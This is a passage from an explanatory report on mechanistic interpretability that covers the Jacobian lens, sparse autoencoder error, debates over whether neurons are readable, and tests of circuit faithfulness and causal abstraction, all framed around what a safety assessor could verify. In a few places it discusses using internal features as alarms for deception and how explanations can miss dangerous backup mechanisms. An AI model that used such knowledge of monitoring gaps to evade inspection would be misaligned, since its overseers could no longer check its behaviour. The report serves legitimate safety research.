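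The descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about a Korean dynasty, a description might name a king whom the passage never mentions. General themes are more reliable than specifics, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. More fundamentally, the verbaliser is itself a large network that nobody understands. It may infer things that the activation doesn't contain, and researchers cannot trace a sentence back to the part of the activation that prompted it. Natural language autoencoders can suggest what a model is representing at a given point and so what to investigate next, but they don't explain the mechanism.

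### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens also translates activations into words, but uses only a single matrix per layer. It improves on an older technique, the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model as if it were the final layer's output. The logit lens works tolerably in late layers but gives mostly nonsense in early ones, where the model represents things differently.

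*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper that Anthropic published in July 2026, corrects for the difference by measuring the effect of small changes. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each number in an output changes when one slightly changes each number in an input. Here the input is the residual stream at some layer, h, and the output is the final residual stream at the same token or a later one. The researchers average this table over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J for each layer, and then compute

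lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

where W_U is the unembedding matrix, "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Averaging over many prompts separates this general tendency from the use the model makes of the activation in one particular text.

An alternative to the Jacobian would be to fit a formula that predicts the final residual stream from the earlier one. According to Nanda, that formula would also capture what the later layers usually compute from the activation. The Jacobian measures the effect of a very small change, which is too weak to trigger those further computations, so it reflects what is already in the activation.

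Each word in the model's vocabulary thus gets its own direction at each layer. The J-space is the set of activations that one can build from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the residual stream, but it has a disproportionate effect on what the model can report. The researchers split the model's representations of concepts into the part inside the J-space and the part outside. They then asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, while they swapped one part of that item's representation for the same part of another's. Swapping the part inside the J-space brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the part outside, which was far larger.

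Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, gives the example of the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Partway through the layers, "spider" appears in the lens, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered 6 instead of 8. Swapping "France" for "China" in the same way changed its answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency together, so all four computations must use the same representation.

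Anthropic commissioned a review from Nanda, who reproduced several of the findings with two collaborators on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. They used only 25 prompts to compute the average. The model's vocabulary includes many Chinese words, and on ambiguous sentences the lens showed Chinese phrases meaning "what does it mean". Steering against these phrases made the model worse at working out the context.

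Using the lens is like seeing the values of some of a program's variables partway through a calculation. Nanda notes that it finds variables but mostly doesn't show how the model computes them. The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, and a list such as "spider", "legs", "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. It also misses whatever the model does without the J-space. When the researchers removed the J-space's contents, the model still wrote fluently and recalled facts, but its multi-step reasoning almost disappeared. A harmful behaviour that training had reinforced until it was automatic might therefore never show up in the lens.

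## How much of a present-day model has been explained?

An assessor who relied on the mechanisms researchers find in a model would need to know their coverage, which is the share of the model's behaviour or computation that they explain. Researchers have come close to full coverage only in networks far smaller than the ones people use.

### Small networks and single tasks

The best-understood trained network is probably the one that does clock-face arithmetic. It has a single layer and adds whole numbers from 0 to 112, starting again at 0 when the total reaches 113. There are only 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, so researchers can check every one. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network scores each candidate answer c to the sum a + b by adding up terms of the form

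cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five values of k. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. A wrong answer may come close to 1 on one term but not on all five. When the researchers removed the parts of the computation that belonged to other values of k, the network did slightly better.

At about the same time, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with about 120 million weights, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some attention heads (the units of an attention layer) detect that "John" appears twice. Others then steer attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name. This circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 heads and reproduces 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". Barez and colleagues count both studies among those that extended the field from image networks to language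 models. But the GPT-2 circuit explains only one sentence pattern in a model that can continue almost any English text.

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried the same approach on Chinchilla, a large model with 70 billion weights. They asked only how the model, once it has worked out the right answer to a multiple-choice question, finds the matching letter. The existing methods worked at this size, and they found a small set of heads that pick out the correct letter. These heads seemed to use the answer's position in the list, such as "second item", rather than the letter B itself.

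The researchers then replaced A, B, C and D with random letters. If the heads tracked only position, the description should have worked just as well, but it now explained only part of what they did. This would worry an assessor, because users routinely change the format of their questions. The study did not examine how Chinchilla knew the right answer.

### Attribution graphs and the error in SAEs

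In 2025, Anthropic applied attribution graphs to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reports that the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they thought they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a person a few hours. The researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as insight, so the figure does not estimate how often the method would give insight into the model's conversations with users.

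The SAEs and transcoders behind such graphs leave out some of the computation. Researchers have used SAEs on models with billions of weights since about mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, but an SAE never rebuilds an activation exactly. To measure the effect of this error, researchers put the rebuilt activation back into the model and see how much its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rises. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a collection of short posts, estimated that inserting a single SAE usually reduced a language model's performance to about that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing circuits requires SAEs at several layers at once, which may make the model even worse.

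Most papers reported the error in a way that made it look small. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 10 when one layer's activations are set to zero and to 2.2 when they are replaced with an SAE's reconstruction. By a common measure, the SAE has recovered 97.5% of the loss, because it avoids 7.8 of the 8 points added by zeroing the layer. But the last few tenths of improvement in loss take by far the most compute to achieve in training. Before training Chinchilla, DeepMind researchers fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 smaller training runs. According to this formula, loss falls towards a floor of about 1.69, and its distance from the floor shrinks roughly in proportion to C^−0.154, where C is the compute used in training. Going from 2.2 to 2.0 cuts that distance from 0.51 to 0.31, which takes about 25 times as much compute.

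Leo Gao of OpenAI largely agreed with Bushnaq and added that researchers should also judge SAEs by how well people can explain their features. Nanda thought the conversion into compute was hard to do properly but guessed that SAEs could be useful despite the error.

For a safety inspector, the main problem is that nobody knows what the missing part contains. Bushnaq pointed out that an SAE might capture only half of a model's features, or a tenth, and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. Rare features hardly affect the average loss, so a feature for nerve agents could be absent from the dictionary without anyone noticing. A small average error therefore doesn't show that the dictionary is the complete list of features Olah would need.

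### Networks trained to be readable

In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025), OpenAI researchers led by Gao trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, to try to make the networks easier to interpret from the start. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit could therefore connect to only a few others, which discourages the network from spreading one function over many units.

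The researchers then set the models simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest group of components, or circuit, that could do it with every other component fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with a similar loss. In the quotation task, one MLP unit detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text.

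Researchers can use a circuit this small to predict a model's behavior. One model judged how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the text so far. The researchers reasoned that a longer text would dilute the average, and they used this to fool the model. This is a small example of design-level understanding, because they predicted the failure from the mechanism instead of finding it by trial and error.

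But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model of similar ability, so a developer could hardly build a leading model this way. The researchers also struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

Parameter decomposition works on already-trained models, so it doesn't require training a new one. But its 2026 results are still on small models, and the version that needs less compute leaves most of the network unexplained.

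### Are single neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped convince the field that networks are tangled, announced that he had changed his mind. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and was previously at OpenAI. He started a dispute about neurons, the individual units of a network.

Researchers had mostly given up on studying neurons one by one. In Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, they had found a neuron that responded to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*). They called neurons with several meanings polysemantic, and superposition became the leading explanation for them. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic scored the neurons of a small model for interpretability, and the median score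 was 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this evidence was misread. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the car-and-cat neuron responds to a V shape that cars and cats share. He also re-examined a circuit that he and Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. They took this for superposition and assumed that later neurons recovered the car from the combination. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network reads the combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

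He backed this up by retraining Inception v1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in a version with a more modern architecture and the same size and training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly interpretable. Neurons in the smaller networks represented coarser concepts, such as many kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict that single neurons respond to unrelated things.

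Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion weights. A neuron in such a model can output positive or negative numbers, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many of the apparent oddities come from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's job expands during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

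Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that one OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and that Cammarata's work particularly interested Altman.

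Other researchers objected. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. He thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Christopher Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. He also thought it used the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Cammarata himself told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it remained an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

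Two papers in November gave his view firmer support. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a Goodfire paper co-written by Cammarata, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a different Qwen model, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. They set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero at each step, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have either a single role or one role that matters far more than the others, although some are genuinely polysemantic.

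Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" in response to two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one asking who wrote the fourth Gospel. The researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

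Cammarata may well be right that neurons are much easier to label than researchers believed in 2023, but his essay gives less reason to think that researchers are close to understanding a present-day model.

### Why the percentages differ

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of neurons whose strong activations fit a short description, while Hilton's is the share of the whole model's workings that people understand. One could measure the latter by writing everything known about the model's mechanisms as a program and comparing its predictions with the model's. If the program did only as well as a model trained with a ten-thousandth of the compute, the explained share would be 0.01%, even if every neuron had an accurate label, because labels don't explain how the neurons work together.

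The count also depends on how strongly a neuron must respond before the response needs explaining. Cammarata writes that the figure shifts with this threshold and with "what you view as 'one thing'", and he advises against treating it as precise. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and researchers might count these responses as one job or three. His figures mostly describe strong activations. Tigges and colleagues defend this choice because they found that strong activations have most of the effect on the output. But they accept a 2.9% rise in loss. For a model with a loss of 2.0, the Chinchilla formula implies that this rise is equivalent to cutting the training compute by about two-thirds.

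A small percentage can also be misleadingly reassuring. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In all four families of models without mixture-of-experts layers, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. A complete explanation of what a model does on a single token would therefore have to cover more neurons in a larger model.

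inneratom-ai also examined how Goodfire arrived at its figure. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, or 7.8%. They left alone one further expert that processes every token. If one counts its neurons too, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai instead ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough for the same loss. All three figures describe the same model.

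The choice of text also matters, because a description that holds on ordinary text may fail on the prompts a safety assessor cares about. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomed the Goodfire results but noted that the original reason for studying networks was to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. testingthewaters adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results apply to those companies' models, whose architectures are secret.

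Even if Cammarata's estimate is right, the unexplained part of a model could still contain a dangerous mechanism. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and therefore about 3.3 million poles. If 2–4% of the poles are not understood, that leaves between 65,000 and 130,000, and such a mechanism might need only a few.

### Could AI systems do the work?

If a person spent an hour on each neuron of Qwen3-32B, labelling them all would take about 800 working years. AI agents can do this work in parallel. In a Goodfire study by Tigges and colleagues, agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. Given only a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A model could also predict a neuron's strong activations token by token. When the researchers switched the neuron off and substituted these predictions, they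 reversed 73% of the damage they judged recoverable.

The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because most text doesn't strongly activate any given neuron. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one passage in a thousand, and a judge using its description is wrong about 5% of passages. Among a thousand random passages, the judge would wrongly flag about 50 and correctly flag one. A description can also be good enough to distinguish text about Colorado from random text, but not from text about Utah.

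The researchers also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This result is more impressive because the descriptions predicted behaviour on inputs the network had not received before. It also doesn't require trusting the agent that wrote the description, because anyone can run the text through the network and read the activation.

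Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons for detecting harmful text. The agent used the passages that activated each neuron most, automated descriptions and readings from the Jacobian lens. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So automated labels carry useful information about what a neuron does.

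Labelling is also the easiest part of the work to divide among agents, because each neuron is a separate job with a fairly clear test of success. The neurons of Qwen3-32B form more than a trillion pairs, so agents could not examine every combination and would need a way to tell which ones matter. The measure that Bushnaq applied to SAEs would be a much harder test for the agents. Researchers would replace all of a model's neurons at once with predictions made from their descriptions, then see how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model that predicts text as well as the altered one.

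## How can one tell whether an explanation is true?

An explanation can match everything a network does in testing, and even fit the results of experiments on its internals, while describing a computation that the network doesn't perform. When researchers estimate how much of a model they have explained, they assume that the explanations are correct.

### Circuits with a hidden backup

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences about Mary and John, and sets three tests for a circuit. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model when researchers switch off everything else. It is complete if it contains every component the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains no others. Faithfulness in this sense is only behavioural, because it compares outputs.

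Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions whenever either of two mechanisms, A or B, is active, and that every test prompt activates both. A researcher finds A, switches off everything else, and still gets the instructions on every prompt. The circuit is perfectly faithful, but if the developer removes A to fix the model, B will still produce the instructions. The explanation also wrongly implies that a prompt activating only B is harmless.

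To catch such errors, Wang and colleagues remove the same set of components, K, from both the circuit C and the whole model M. If F measures performance on the task, the difference

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every choice of K. Let F be 1 if the instructions appear and 0 if they don't. When K is A, the circuit scores 0 and the model scores 1, so the difference is as large as it can be. Adding B to the circuit closes the gap. Both mechanisms also pass the test for minimality: removing A alone changes nothing, but removing it after B does.

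GPT-2 small has backups of this kind. Wang and colleagues measured the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", which averaged 3.56. When they switched off all the heads that copy the right name to the output, the difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying, an effect known as self-repair. Of the eight backup heads they identified, four had already behaved much like the main ones, but the rest had not. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

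The test for faithfulness would not have revealed the backups. A simpler circuit without them came within 0.1 of the model's score, while the full circuit of 26 heads missed it by 0.46. The full circuit did better on completeness when the researchers removed heads at random or a whole group at a time. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, and when the researchers searched for the most damaging ones, they found a difference of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, nearly as large as the model's original score. One of the field's best-known circuits therefore fails the researchers' hardest test. According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), some researchers worry that sampling too few subsets gives unreliable results, so they remove the whole circuit from the model and check whether the rest can still do the task.

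The result also depends on what replaces a head's output when the head is switched off. Wang and colleagues used the head's average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the information about which name was repeated. Setting outputs to zero gave noisier results. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) kept 67 heads active at the point where the model answers and replaced the output of every other head there. When the replacements were averages over ordinary text, the margin in favour of the right answer fell from 1.13 to around −0.8, so the circuit preserved none of the behaviour. A developer who reports only one kind of replacement may have picked the one that gives the circuit the best score.

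### Convincing labels and good reconstructions

In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an early Google language model. They looked for a common theme in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron. The theme could seem obvious in one collection of text, but another collection suggested a different theme for the same neuron. This can happen because each collection covers only part of what a neuron responds to. For example, a neuron that responds to both chess and medieval battles would look like a chess neuron to anyone who studied it using only text from a games forum.

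A label can accurately describe what activates a feature without describing how the feature affects the network's output. For example, a feature might activate only on recipes for poison but affect only the layout of ingredient lists. Suppressing it would not stop the model from giving out the recipes.

A label can also be accurate in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues replaced the weights of language models with random numbers of similar size, then trained SAEs on the resulting activations. The models had between 70 million and about 7 billion weights. The researchers had a language model label 100 features from each SAE and tested whether the labels identified the words that activated each feature. In many cases, especially in the larger models, the labels scored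 about as well as those for the trained models, and the SAEs rebuilt the activations about as accurately. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers fed a model random noise in place of words.

A network with random weights still passes along information about which word it received, so an SAE can find a feature for "serendipity" in it, but the network cannot use that feature to predict text. An SAE can therefore reconstruct an activation without capturing the computation, because the activation also contains information about the input that the network may never use. One difference Heap and colleagues found is that features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those in random models mostly responded to one or a few. SAEs on trained models probably do capture learned computation, but the usual scores don't measure it. Even a replacement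 model built from transcoders may match the original on one wording of a prompt and diverge on another.

The features an SAE finds also depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different random starting weights, and found that only 30% of the features were shared. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. This is a serious problem for Olah's plan to check every feature, because an inspector who approved one SAE's features might have found something alarming in another's.

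### Many explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's tests would single out one explanation even in a network small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that each computed the function perfectly on their own. They could interpret each circuit as a sequence of logic gates in an average of 536 ways, giving more than 45,000 explanations in all. For example, one explanation might be that the network detects whether at least one input is 1 and then rules out the case where both are, while another might be that it separately detects the case where only the first input is 1 and the case where only the second is.

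When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, which gives some hope for language models, since they have to do many things with the same weights. But nobody has shown that the problem disappears in large models. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes earlier work in which a method for finding circuits in transformers gave markedly different results when researchers paraphrased the prompts.

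Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if they all serve the practical purpose. For an assessor, that means they must all support the same safety claim. The exclusive-or network has only four basic inputs, and every explanation gives the right answer on all of them, so the choice between explanations matters only to someone who wants to modify the network. With a language model, two explanations that match on every tested prompt may imply different behaviour on untested ones. Researchers have had to revise published explanations even for small networks that learned group arithmetic.

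### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a more demanding test. Researchers write down an algorithm they think the network uses, change a step in the algorithm and the corresponding activations in the network, and check whether both outputs change in the same way.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the example of a task in which a network receives two pairs of symbols. It should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

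1. B₁ records whether the first two symbols are the same.
2. B₂ records whether the last two are the same.
3. The answer is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". Changing B₁ to "different" changes the algorithm's answer to "yes". To test the network, researchers run it on another input whose first pair doesn't match, and copy the activations they think hold B₁ into the original run. If the network now answers "yes", it agrees with the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the two answers agree.

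The researchers first have to decide which activations hold B₁. Geiger and colleagues report that, in a network trained on this task, no group of individual units matched B₁, but certain directions in activation space did. Researchers usually find such directions by training a mapping so that the swaps produce the predicted outputs. As *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) notes, a claim that a network implements an algorithm is always relative to such a mapping.

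Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes uninformative if researchers may use any reversible mapping, because under fairly mild conditions every algorithm for a task then fits every network that performs the task. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at every layer some activation can produce each possible output. A complicated enough mapping can then carry out the algorithm in the network's place by acting as a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activation, works out the algorithm's answer after the swap, and supplies an activation that makes the rest of the network give that answer.

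This also happened in experiments. On the Mary and John task, flexible mappings reached 100% accuracy in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear mappings, which can only rotate the activations, came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

### Can simpler mappings solve the problem?

The natural response is to allow only linear mappings. These can do much less of the computation themselves, and they fit the hypothesis that features are directions. But researchers will then miss anything a network represents nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in a mapping.

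Even linear mappings can mislead, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed in November. Their simplest example is a model with one extra unit that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, but has no effect on anything. Write part of the activation as two numbers. The first is this unit, at −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. The second controls the verb, with a negative value producing "is" and a positive one "are". For sentences with a single subject, the activations might be

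man: (−1, −½)  woman: (1, −½)

Suppose the mapping reads the diagonal direction (1, 1). Replacing the man's value along this diagonal with the woman's adds (1, 1) to his activation and gives (0, ½), which changes the verb to "are". Someone judging by this swap would conclude that the model uses the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, but it does not. The swap changes the verb because the diagonal combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output.

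The researchers found a mapping with this effect in a real language model, using a method only slightly more flexible than rotation. They also tested a more plausible claim about how Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. Two directions seemed to hold the carried 1, because swapping values along them could change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But removing both directions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random directions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't need these directions to add, but it isn't conclusive, because self-repair could also explain the small drop, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge.

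### Predictions and known answers

Geiger and colleagues accept that a flexible mapping can make almost any algorithm fit a network, but argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new circumstances. For example, a network that really compares pairs for sameness should be able to handle new kinds of symbol. They cite Huang and colleagues, who found that knowing where a model holds an algorithm's variables helped predict its behaviour on variants of a task, such as one with prices in an unfamiliar currency.

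Wang and colleagues made a prediction of this kind. Their circuit finds the right name by detecting which one is repeated, so repeating both names should lead the model to make mistakes. They added "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the sentence, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time. When the extra sentence was about John instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time. The researchers admitted that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit, and that they did not fully understand why it worked.

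Such a prediction is more convincing if researchers record it before running the test, as medical researchers do when they register a trial's outcome measure in advance. Otherwise, researchers can adjust the explanation to fit the result or report only the predictions that succeeded. It also helps if somebody else chooses the test inputs.

Researchers can also check their methods on models whose workings they already know. Tracr, a tool that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct explanation is the program. A method that cannot recover the program deserves little trust on a model nobody understands. Success is weaker evidence that a method will work on trained models, because their mechanisms may be much messier than compiled ones. Researchers can also test a method on a network with random weights, where any learned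 algorithm it finds is a false positive.

### What an assessor could require

Barez and colleagues propose judging explanations by several measures at once, including how much of the behaviour they cover, whether they still hold with new random seeds and paraphrased prompts, and whether they help people predict what the model will do. They recommend comparing each circuit with random sets of the same number of components. They say a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

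An assessor could reasonably ask for all of this, and for a search for the worst combinations of parts to remove, with results from more than one way of removing them. The developer should also run the same method on a randomised copy of the model and on a deliberately false algorithm, and report how well the false explanations scored.

The importance of each test depends on the claim. If a developer wants to use a feature as an alarm for deception, the feature has to track deception reliably, but it doesn't have to be the model's only representation of deception. If a developer claims to have removed a dangerous ability, completeness matters most, because a single backup path would make the claim false.

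Tests of an explanation have the same statistical limits as tests of behaviour, so showing that its predictions fail less than once in a billion prompts would again take about 3 billion trials. To justify more confidence than testing allows, the developer would need reasons to think the mechanism works the same way on untested prompts.

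## Can large networks be broken down into mechanisms at all?

Every test of an explanation assumes that the network contains a mechanism to explain. Some critics doubt that large networks do, or doubt that anyone could use the mechanisms if they exist. Their arguments tend to conflate three questions: whether the mechanisms exist, whether people can understand all of them, and whether a safety claim requires understanding all of them. The answers can differ, as they do for a national telephone directory, which is too long for anyone to learn but has a simple structure, so a short program can check that every phone number has the right length.

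### Emergence

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and his co-author Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the field rests on a mistaken assumption. One of their arguments runs roughly as follows:

1. A complex system has a huge number of parts with countless weak, nonlinear connections between them, and it has properties that the parts lack.
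2. Scientists understand such systems through high-level patterns. Meteorologists do not follow every molecule of air, and psychologists do not add up the contribution of every neuron.
3. Large neural networks are complex systems.
4. Researchers should therefore study networks from the top down, without assuming that a readable mechanism lies behind each behaviour.

Hendrycks and Hiscott compare a model's decision to a driver's choice between two adjacent parking spaces, which may result from many small influences that the driver could never list. They also note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, describes such results as incompatible with a purely circuit-based account of networks.

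The layer-removal results are weaker evidence than this suggests, because a network can keep working without a component that has an identifiable function, just as a person can live with one kidney. GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when researchers switch off the main ones. Each layer also only adds to the residual stream, so removing one leaves the contributions of earlier layers in place. Redundancy does make an explanation of one component a poor guide to the whole network.

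The second premise also fails to account for how scientists use mechanisms to explain complex systems. Meteorologists explain a thunderstorm as warm, moist air rising and cooling until its water vapour condenses, which releases heat and drives the air higher. The parts of this mechanism are far larger than molecules. Philosophers of science generally describe a mechanism as a set of parts whose organised activities produce a phenomenon, and the parts can be of any size. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) adds that mechanisms are nested, so what biologists treat as a simple activity of a cell is itself produced by a mechanism inside the cell. On this view, no level is uniquely correct, and researchers need not find a single true way to divide up a network.

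The philosophers Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend that researchers copy the life sciences. Biologists divide a system's behaviour into simpler functions, assign each function to a part, then put the parts back together to see whether they produce the behaviour. Kästner and Crook's main example is a circuit that Olah and colleagues found in the image network Inception v1. It detects curves and spans five layers and about 50,000 weights. Filters that respond to simple striped patterns feed detectors for lines, which feed detectors for curves. Olah's team tested the curve detectors on artificial curves with different colours and fills, to rule out the possibility that they responded only to particular curved objects. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following the team's description of the original, and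 it responded to images much as the original did.

At least one large trained network therefore contains a mechanism that people can describe and rebuild. But the early layers of an image network are probably among the easiest places to find one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still describes a substantial gap between explaining a behaviour in GPT-2 small and explaining planning or deception in a leading model.

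### Nearly decomposable systems

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1962) gave a more general reason to expect that people can take complex systems apart. He accepted that working out such a system's behaviour from its parts is far from trivial, but he thought that many complex systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning that the parts within a subsystem interact much more strongly than the subsystems do with one another.

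His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, fairly good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Suppose one room has cubicles at 10 and 30 degrees, and the next room has cubicles at 20 and 40. After a few hours, the first room is at about 20 degrees and the second at about 30. After several days, both are at 25. In the short run, one can predict each room's temperatures while ignoring the other room. In the long run, each room affects the other only through its average temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict both.

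If networks are like this, researchers can study one part at a time and summarise its effect on the rest. The Jacobian lens experiment that swapped France for China is some evidence that they are, because several computations seemed to depend on one shared summary of the country.

Simon also explained why such systems should be common. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. The first must start again whenever a telephone call interrupts him, while the second builds stable units of ten parts and loses only the unit he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, the first finishes about 44 watches in a million attempts. Simon estimated that he needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as the second. Evolution should likewise build complex organisms much faster if it can use stable intermediate forms.

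This reasoning applies poorly to trained networks, because training adjusts all the weights together and interrupting it doesn't destroy the progress already made. Networks may become modular for other reasons, such as the advantage of reusing one computation for many tasks, but the watchmaker parable doesn't show that they must.

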